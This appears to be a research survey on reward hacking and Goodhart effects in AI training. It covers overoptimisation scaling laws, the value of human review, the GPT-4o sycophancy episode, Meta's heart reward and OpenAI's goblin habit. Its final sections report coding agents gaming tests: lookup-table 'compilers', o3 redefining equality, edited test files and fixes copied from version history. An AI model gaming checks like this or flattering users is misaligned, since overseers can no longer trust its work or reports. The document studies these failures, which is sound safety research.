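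This comparison is looser than METR's, because the index and Epoch's work tasks cover different things, whereas METR's maintainers judged the same patches that had passed the tests. Epoch also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing it makes sense if the aim is to find what models can't yet do, but the remaining tasks therefore overstate how often people would reject a model's work in general.

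Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark that tests whether maintainers would merge a change. More than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each. A solution scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, one that must be met before a merge. Some criteria cover requirements that the request leaves out but the code makes fairly plain, such as fixing the same bug in a neighbouring part of the program. When the benchmark launched in October, Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score, 45.5%.

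In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain that maintainers write FrontierCode's criteria, but tests, rubrics and other verifiers apply them. A FrontierCode score is therefore still a proxy, although it probably captures more of what maintainers want than the tests attached to an old patch do. Lu and colleagues report that its false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's.

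Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own models, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure code quality. But its model SWE-2 fell from third of the eight models compared on FrontierCode 1.1, with 50.0%, to sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9%.

### When an omission becomes gaming

When maintainers reject code that passes the tests, the disagreement measures what the tests leave out. It becomes gaming only when selection or training leads the producer to exploit the omission, and none of these studies was designed to detect that. In both METR studies, the agents couldn't see the tests they had to pass. In the earlier one, METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online, and found that none of the remaining patches contained code written to fit particular tests.

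Harder selection makes a fault more common only if the fault raises the score, as with the race condition that made a program faster but not the accidental one. A survey of rejected patches can't separate these two kinds of fault, because it would count a patch with no documentation and a patch that skips a slow safety check to gain speed as the same kind of disagreement between reviewers and automated checks.

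Training makes poor coverage and gaming even harder to tell apart. METR points out that developers train models on rewards that a program can compute, which might make the models better at what tests measure than at everything else. A model trained this way could neglect documentation because training never rewarded it. It could also have learned shortcuts that earned full reward during training. Neither a rejected patch nor a count of rejected patches shows which of these happened.

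*Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) gives some indirect evidence on this. It reports that Cognition made SWE-2 by training another model, Kimi K3, further with reinforcement learning. SWE-2 scored 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 1.1. Both models scored much lower on the stricter version 2.0, but SWE-2 still led by 6.2 points. If the extra training had mainly taught SWE-2 to exploit gaps in the older criteria, its lead should have shrunk. The training therefore probably brought a real improvement, unless both benchmarks have the same gaps, which is possible because they come from the same company and use much the same method.

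A direct experiment would use one producer and one set of tests, increase the optimisation pressure in steps, and ask maintainers to judge the passing patches at each step. If the share they reject rises with the pressure, optimisation is producing patches that score better by leaving out things the tests don't check. METR's trend figures are a poor substitute because they compare five models from two companies, and those models differ in much more than how heavily they were trained on tests.

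## Why selecting on a fixed score widens the gap

In simple cases, we can calculate how selecting harder on a score changes the quality of the winning work. The result depends on how the score goes wrong. Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four forms of Goodhart's law, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart needs only a noisy score. If *G* is an item's true value and *M* is its score, then

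M = G + noise.

An item with a very high score is probably good, but its score probably also reflects some luck, so its true value tends to be lower than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable, because every inexact measure contains some error, and selecting for high scores also selects for that error.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches items unlike those used to check the score. A wind gauge may be accurate up to its design limit and read too low beyond it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from language models. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length well after extra words stop helping.

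In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score by changing something that does not produce the true value. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding a vague answer doesn't make it informative. Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. In the possibly apocryphal story behind the name "cobra effect", the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money.

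The email validator that always returns "true" is a case of extremal Goodhart if the agent produces it by chance, and of adversarial Goodhart if the agent writes it because it knows what the tests check. An agent that knows the tests will produce this code far more often than one that finds it by chance.

### Picking the best of n

Suppose a producer writes *n* candidates and a program keeps the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-*n* sampling. Each candidate's true value and noise are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

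The highest of *n* standard normal draws averages about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Each score is the sum of two such draws, one for true value and one for noise, so its standard deviation is √2 and the winning score averages 2.18, 3.55 or 4.58. True value and noise contribute equally to the spread of scores, so each makes up half of the winning score on average, which is 1.09, 1.77 or 2.29.

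Harder selection widens the gap between score and value from 1.09 at *n* = 10 to 2.29 at *n* = 1,000, but it still finds better work. A team with only this problem would overestimate the work it selects but would be right to keep searching.

Now suppose that each candidate has a 0.001 probability of being an exploit, which always gets the highest score but has a true value of −5. The probability that at least one of n candidates is an exploit, and therefore that an exploit wins, is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Finally, suppose a checkpoint catches 90% of winning exploits and replaces each with the best honest candidate.

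| Candidates | Value without exploits | Chance an exploit wins | Value with exploits | Value with exploits and a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.13 | 1.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63% | −2.3 | 1.8 |

Without the checkpoint, the winner's expected value peaks at about 1.27 with around 40 candidates. Beyond about 350 candidates, the winner is worth less on average than a candidate picked at random. The winning score keeps rising, so a team that watches only the score will think it is making steady progress.

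The example assumes that candidates are independent, that the exploit rate is constant and that the checkpoint never rejects honest work. It also assumes that every replacement is honest, which makes the checkpoint look more effective than it would be, because about a quarter of batches of 1,000 candidates contain two or more exploits. If the reviewer had to work down the ranking and caught each exploit with 90% probability, the expected value would be about 1.6 instead of 1.8.

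By this arithmetic, any check would work as well as a human reviewer if it caught the same exploits and nobody selected candidates to pass it. The argument for a human reviewer is that people can recognise violations of intent that nobody wrote into the score.

Exploits don't have to score highest every time to cause a decline. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-*n* as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores are more spread out, accuracy first rises with *n* and then falls. With few candidates the averages matter most, and with many the extremes do. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

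n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, *n*\* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is about 3,000. A team that hasn't measured the spread of its wrong answers' scores can't know which case it is in.

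Yano and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop without knowing which answers are correct. The method fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher average contains the correct answers. This assumption seems reasonable for ordinary mistakes but would fail on the exploits in the worked example, because they have the highest scores.

Robot control provides some evidence on how often this matters. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests verifiers with deliberate errors in how they predict or score a robot's actions. In one group of tasks, which the researchers singled out because it showed more reward hacking, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. Across all 60 cases, safe completion rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% for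 a perfect verifier. So the flawed verifiers usually reduced the benefit of searching without making it harmful.

### What Gao and colleagues measured

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of this rise and fall in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Human labels would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement. The researchers used its preferences to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

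They fitted one formula for best-of-*n* and another for reinforcement learning (RL):

R_bon(d) = d(α_bon − β_bon d)

R_RL(d) = d(α_RL − β_RL log d)

*R* is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far optimisation has moved the distribution of answers from the starting model's. The coefficient α describes how much the gold score gains as *d* grows, and β describes how quickly that gain erodes. Their values depend on the optimisation method and on the proxy's size and training data. The logarithm is natural, and the RL formula does not hold near *d* = 0.

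For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and then declines. The formula came from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation.

The KL divergence for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the worked example can be put on the same scale. Without exploits, the winner's true value is between 0.92 and 0.94 times *d* at all three values of *n*, so it rises almost in a straight line with *d*, as in the formula when β is zero. Gao and colleagues link α to regressional Goodhart and attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart. This fits the example, where noise flattens the slope and only the exploits make the curve turn down.

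The curve in this example falls more abruptly than Gao and colleagues' curves, because the number of candidates, and with it the chance of drawing an exploit, grows exponentially with *d*². Sudden collapses also happen in practice. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which true and proxy rewards rose together until the true reward collapsed. A team that checks only occasionally has some chance of noticing a gradual decline, but a collapse may happen between checks.

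These results are old, and the exact coefficients don't carry over to current models. The experiment used a gold model in place of people, so it missed any difference between the labels and what people wanted. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could.

Later studies found similar patterns in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained with a weak verifier peaked at step 200, while one trained with a stronger verifier was still improving at the last checkpoint.

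*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested how much additional preference data helps, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that quantity by only about 40%. A formula based on log *M* fits almost as well, so the exact law is uncertain, but under either formula the returns to more data diminish quickly. The paper likens the process to using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a bell curve, which is essentially the worked example without its exploits.

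Refreshing the proxy may help more. If a team trains a new reward model *k* times at equal distances along the way, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of

β_RL d log k.

Four rounds would therefore add about 1.39 β_RL *d*. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be summed. Refreshing doesn't change α, so the loss to noise remains.

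### Incomplete proxies and periodic updates

Some proxies go wrong because they omit things that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse a world with several valuable attributes and limited resources. A person tells a robot to increase some of those attributes and doesn't mention the others. (The robot stands for any AI system.)

The paper's example is a content feed whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and limited space and attention keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1 and diversity and well-being each start at 7, so utility is 16. The designers ask only for more revenue and engagement.

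At first, following this instruction helps, because small losses in diversity and well-being allow large gains in revenue and engagement. Utility reaches 20 when all four attributes equal 5, but the proxy keeps rising after that. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, diversity and well-being at zero, and a total utility of 14.1, which leaves the designers worse off than when they started.

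Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove when this must happen. If the optimisation converges, it drives every attribute omitted from the proxy to its minimum. The loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility *u*, the feasible states worth at least *u* form a closed and bounded set.) Diminishing returns are one common reason for this. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the feed example, the floor of zero limits the loss.

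Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person look at the world at regular intervals and either change the proxy or switch the robot off. These checks don't help against a robot that destroys an omitted attribute for almost no gain. The only safe choice with such a robot is to switch it off at once. So they assume an efficient robot, which gives up an omitted attribute only to gain more of a listed one.

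The person should then list the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which are those that add the most utility for the resources they use. In the feed, sensitivity starts at 0.5 for revenue and engagement, but only about 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Any gain on a proxy made of the listed attributes is also a gain in utility, as long as the system stays close enough to its current state. This is guaranteed if the robot, moving at top speed, can't leave that safe region before the next update. In the feed, the designers can let the system run until all four attributes reach 5, then stop it and keep the full 20.

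Periodic human updates prevent the decline only if they come quickly enough and the person can see the state of the world, including the attributes the proxy leaves out. A manager who looks only at revenue and engagement figures would let optimization continue past the feed's best point, however often the figures arrive.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a training method. In each round, a system optimises the current proxy, someone compares its behaviour with that of a reference system, and the method mainly lowers the reward for actions that the proxy overrated. The method matched or beat the alternatives on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks and needed substantially fewer comparisons. But a formula generated the preferences in those experiments, so they don't show how well people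 would make these comparisons.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. They illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

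That safety is lost if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and nothing else has a higher expected proxy reward than one that always cleans only the kitchen (0.5 against 0), but a lower expected true reward (0.5 against 1).

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a system can choose any probabilities for its actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every behaviour as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. When the set of behaviours is finite, useful unhackable proxies exist. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition, that the behaviours must not all lie on a single line when plotted by how often they lead to each action in each situation.

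Language models choose their outputs with adjustable probabilities, so the negative result is probably the more relevant one for them. It shows that a bad trade exists somewhere, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking, and several flawed evaluators in the access-control experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues did no harm. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* therefore goes too far when it cites Skalse and colleagues and calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective.

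### When removing people becomes dangerous

These results suggest that removing people from review is most dangerous when search is strong, the signal stays fixed, the producer can reach exploits and model its grader, and the consequences arrive before anyone can correct them.

In the worked example, removing the checkpoint lowers expected value by about 0.05 with 10 candidates, 0.6 with 100 and 4.2 with 1,000. The chance of accepting at least one exploit also grows with the number of searches, reaching 99% for a team that picks the best of 100 candidates for each of 50 tasks.

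How many more wrong answers the signal accepts depends on whether it stays fixed. If somebody finds the first exploit and adds a test that blocks it, later tasks are safer. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record alone can't reveal the exploit. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automated checks such as tests.) If all the evidence comes from the verifier, a run in which every accepted answer is correct produces the same record as one in which some are wrong. More verdicts from the same verifier don't help, but audits do because they reveal whether particular accepted answers are correct.

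By design, the proof assumes no outside knowledge about which answers are right. The result therefore rules out relying on the reward curve, but not automated monitoring, because a model judge that recognises "return true" as a cheat adds such knowledge.

The value of a checkpoint also depends on whether the producer can find any exploits. If only one candidate in 100,000 were an exploit, the best of 1,000 would still be worth about 2.2 without a reviewer. The 8-bit adder has no exploits because its tests cover every input.

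Training can bring exploits within reach. Let *p* be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so the share of answers that are both accepted and correct is *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* rises from 50% to 60% while *q* rises from 10% to 30%, the reward goes up but correct answers fall from 45% to 42%. Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls whenever

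p(dq/dt) > (1 − q)(dp/dt),

meaning that the shift towards wrong answers outweighs the gain from higher acceptance. They also find a possible feedback loop. As accepted errors become more common, they contribute more to each training update, which can make them more common still. An exploit rate of 0.001 at the start of training may therefore be much higher later on.

A producer that can model its grader can look for exploits deliberately instead of finding them by chance. If it recognises what the tests check and aims for a gap, the exploit rate might be one in ten. Ten candidates would then include at least one exploit 65% of the time, about as often as 1,000 did before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. This is part of a broad hypothesis, not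 the result of one decisive experiment, but it identifies a risk that counting candidates would miss. Such a producer might also choose exploits that human reviewers tend to overlook, which would push the detection rate below the example's 90%.

The harm also depends on how soon somebody can undo it. Suppose a team has no reviewer but reverses each bad release after a tenth of the damage, so the loss from each exploit is 0.5 instead of 5. With 1,000 candidates, the expected value rises from −2.3 to about 0.5, which removes most of the loss but is still well below the 1.8 with a checkpoint. Fast correction is realistic for a website with good monitoring and a working rollback, but it can't recover a payment that has left the business or data that nobody stored.

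## What happened when human judgement stopped or was overruled

The most direct test of what happens when feedback stops early is older than ChatGPT. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the score. Instead, somebody watched pairs of clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picked the one in which better things happened. A reward model learned to predict these choices, on the assumption that the probability of picking clip 1 is

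exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)],

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips. If clip 1 leads by 1, the predicted probability is 73%. The agent practised against the reward model while new clips of its latest behaviour went out for comparison, so the reward model could keep up with the agent.

Christiano and colleagues also trained agents on comparisons collected only at the start, to test whether continuing to collect feedback during training mattered. In this part of the work, a program made all the choices, favouring whichever clip earned more of the true reward. This removed human error, so the main difference between the agents was when the feedback was collected.

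The agents that received feedback only early in training performed poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which could lead to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward because its clips came from the start of training. A beginner at Pong constantly misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so the reward model probably learned a lot about losing points and very little about scoring from those clips.

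The results average only three runs per game and five per robot task, and the early-only Atari agents had 5,000 comparisons, compared with 5,500 for the others. That difference can't explain the Pong result, because agents with continuing feedback came close to ordinary training on the true score with only 3,300 comparisons. A more important limitation is that a program made the comparisons instead of people, but in the paper's other experiments, contractors' choices usually worked about as well as the program's or slightly worse.

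### Fresh preferences for language models

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's early assistants and picked the better of two replies at each turn, and a reward model learned from their choices. To test how far they could trust the reward model, the researchers split the data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised an assistant against one and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores than the held-out one. Bai and colleagues attributed this to a shortage of comparisons between very good answers.

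To fix this, the researchers had crowdworkers judge the newest models about once a week, added the new choices to the old ones, and retrained both the reward model and the assistant. The first results favoured the refreshed assistants, but these also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled comparison. They trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons of the early models' replies, and another on the same number split evenly among replies from the early models, replies that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and replies from the refreshed models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second assistant. Both used the same amount of human judgement, so the gain came from showing people newer replies. The comparison used only one pair of training runs and covered only helpfulness.

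Continued human feedback didn't make up for a badly chosen question. To study harmful behaviour, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the *more* harmful of two replies, so the data didn't show what an excellent answer to a harmful request looks like. At one stage, many of the assistants recommended therapy or other professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured how much each refresh helps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Bai and colleagues used. A large reward model stood in for the human labellers through four rounds of collecting preferences, retraining the proxy and optimising against it. With one round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, models that restarted from the original model each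 time kept a positive score even at that divergence. This held even when the proxy was trained only on the newest round's preferences, so the improvement didn't depend on having more data, although combining data from all the rounds worked best. The gains mostly levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

Some of the damage was hard to undo. When each round continued training the previous round's model rather than the original, the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, despite the new preferences. A team that brings people back after a long stretch of automated scoring may therefore have to discard the model as well as the score.

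*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger benefit. Its system, built at Google DeepMind, updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. A reward model again stood in for people in making those choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the system matched a conventional one that had collected 200,000 on answers from the starting model. This tenfold difference may not all come from fresh feedback, because the system also used the reward model's uncertainty to pick which answers to compare, and it used a modified training update. Fresh feedback wasn't enough by itself even in simulation, since earlier methods with continuing feedback collapsed after enough training. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal.

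Outsiders would find it hard to repeat these comparisons with real people. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) advises collecting preferences on the current family of models, but notes that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

A program might also refresh the signal. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model reads answers and their scores during training, looks for undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to favour, and writes penalties for it. With the reward model alone, scores kept rising in both of the paper's tasks while results on outside benchmarks fell. This approach updates the signal without a person, but the language model has to recognise that the rewarded behaviour is undesirable.

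### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had plenty of fresh human feedback when it prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, alongside other updates including changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honest or useful answers. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

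The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The small group of users in the A/B test also seemed to like the new version. These users were also more likely to come back to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

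Accounts differ on whether human reviewers identified the model's sycophancy. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be partly true. OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and the complaint may never have reached the formal test results. If Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account is right, the reviewers identified the problem and were overruled.

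OpenAI chose to launch an update that had good metrics despite its testers' subjective doubts. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

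The rollback was fast, but it only restored the previous version, from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. A rollback doesn't help much if the earlier version passed the same review process with the same fault.

OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an opt-in trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

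The misleading signal came from people, and there's no reason to think their clicks were insincere. But the A/B test relied partly on the kind of click that training had just started to reward, so a model that had learned to attract thumbs-ups would look better in the test. Only the expert testers are known to have noticed the problem, and they had no veto.

OpenAI's own account makes it fairly clear that a binding human check would have stopped this release, but the evidence that the thumbs reward caused the sycophancy is much weaker. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and the newspaper's account gives the same cause. OpenAI's later post-mortem is more cautious, suggesting that each of the changes may have contributed and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. The researchers in the Pong experiment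 could rerun training with little changed except the timing of the feedback, but neither of OpenAI's posts describes a version of the update without the thumbs reward.

The software developer Willison (2025) concluded that the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the "vibe checks". That seems right for this launch, though it's easier to say in hindsight. "Slightly off" is a vague objection, and OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. Launches that go well despite testers' doubts don't get a public post-mortem, so one failure can't show how much weight such doubts deserve.

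### Hearts at Meta

A better-controlled experiment at Meta makes the explanation based on clicks more plausible. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on one of Meta AI's messages, which happens to about one message in a thousand. Across ten earlier models not trained to collect hearts, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the live rate of hearts, which made it a well-validated proxy by ordinary standards.

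Han and colleagues then trained three otherwise identical versions of a model, giving the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts from live users. Hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3, compared with the version without the heart reward. Helpfulness scores fell more at the higher weight, while safety scores fell by a similar amount at both weights. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone.

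Too much optimisation also produced repetitive sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly, so adding a farewell can attract hearts, which would count as success in the A/B test, without improving the answer.

The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so this is stronger evidence than the GPT-4o case that rewarding users' reactions can itself shift a model's behaviour. However, a heart is a different signal from a thumbs-up, and reward models produced the helpfulness and safety scores, so it is uncertain how large a trade-off people would see.

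### The goblins

The GPT-4o fault lasted a few days in its worst form, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes another that lasted through several generations of models. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including a playful one called Nerdy, and OpenAI trained its models with a reward meant to encourage that style. The reward unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures. OpenAI later compared answers to the same problems and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

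People noticed the problem before any metric showed it. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't look especially alarming, and the habit continued.

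The goblin problem became more obvious with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of its responses. The company used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs with and without the creatures. This comparison led OpenAI to the reward.

The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but the habit spread. During training, mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI also reused model-written answers as examples for later training, which gave the habit a second way to spread. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

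OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training. Employees noticed that it kept mentioning goblins when they first tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the mentions. The March changes did not meet Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for useful human updates, that they come before the system has moved too far. People saw the problem in time, but they didn't trace it to its source before GPT-5.5 had started training on the same material.

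Nobody had removed or overruled a reviewer in this case, so it's weaker evidence about human checkpoints than the GPT-4o launch. Rogero includes it in a survey of reward hacking as an example of a feedback loop. The link from the reward to the Nerdy goblins is well supported, because OpenAI compared scores for answers to the same problems. The rest of the explanation is less certain. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, which fits the idea that the habit passed through reused answers. But OpenAI doesn't describe a training run that kept the reward and left those answers out, so it's unclear how much of the spread came from the reward and how much from the reused answers.

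## Test suites: how they are gamed and hardened

Training coding models on tests instead of on people's reactions is appealing largely because a model can flatter a user into a thumbs-up, but flattery doesn't change what a program outputs. Models game tests in other ways, which leave traces in the code and in the log of the agent's commands, so researchers can count how often they do it.

### From a bug fix to a reward

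*The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen Team turns the history of public software projects into training tasks. An automated pipeline takes a merged change that fixed a reported problem and separates the fix from the tests that came with it. A model then works on the unfixed code as it would on a SWE-bench problem, except that the test results determine its training reward. The pipeline uses a task only if the tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix.

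This shows that the tests distinguish the original fix from no fix, but they may still accept a wrong fix that nobody has tried. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public benchmarks for training coding models, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Such errors don't average out over a long training run, because the same wrong program passes every time and the error is always in favour of wrong code.

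The tests also check only the finished code. If two agents submit identical patches, one after an hour of debugging and the other after finding the project's own fix online, both get full marks. A company that only wants the bug fixed may not care, but in training, rewarding the second agent also reinforces looking up the answer, which doesn't help with a bug that nobody has fixed yet. A human reviewer who reads only the final patch can't tell the two cases apart either.

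### Passing without solving the task

Special-casing means writing code that handles the tests' particular inputs and little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to write a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in that table, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The same search had earlier produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the selection rule ranked the table above it because the table's visible score was higher.

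An agent can also alter the check itself. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, describes a case in which OpenAI's o3 redefined equality so that any comparison with the correct answer succeeded. Other agents edit the test files or interfere with the program that runs them.

Finally, an agent can look up a known answer. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-Bench Pro. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix, mostly from the public web and sometimes from the project's version history, instead of working it out.

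Models also game tests during training. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a model at the AI company Poolside whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it ahead of much larger models. The gain was implausibly large, as it was with the key-value store that didn't store its values, and other benchmarks showed no such jump. The staff grew suspicious and found that the model was reading the fixes out of the version history.

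### How often it happens

METR's figures from mid-2025 show that an early version of o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually gamed one of those tasks in every run. METR suggests that o3 gamed RE-Bench more because it could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder. Staff confirmed each case by hand, but only after a model had flagged the run or its score was unusually high, so they probably missed some cases.

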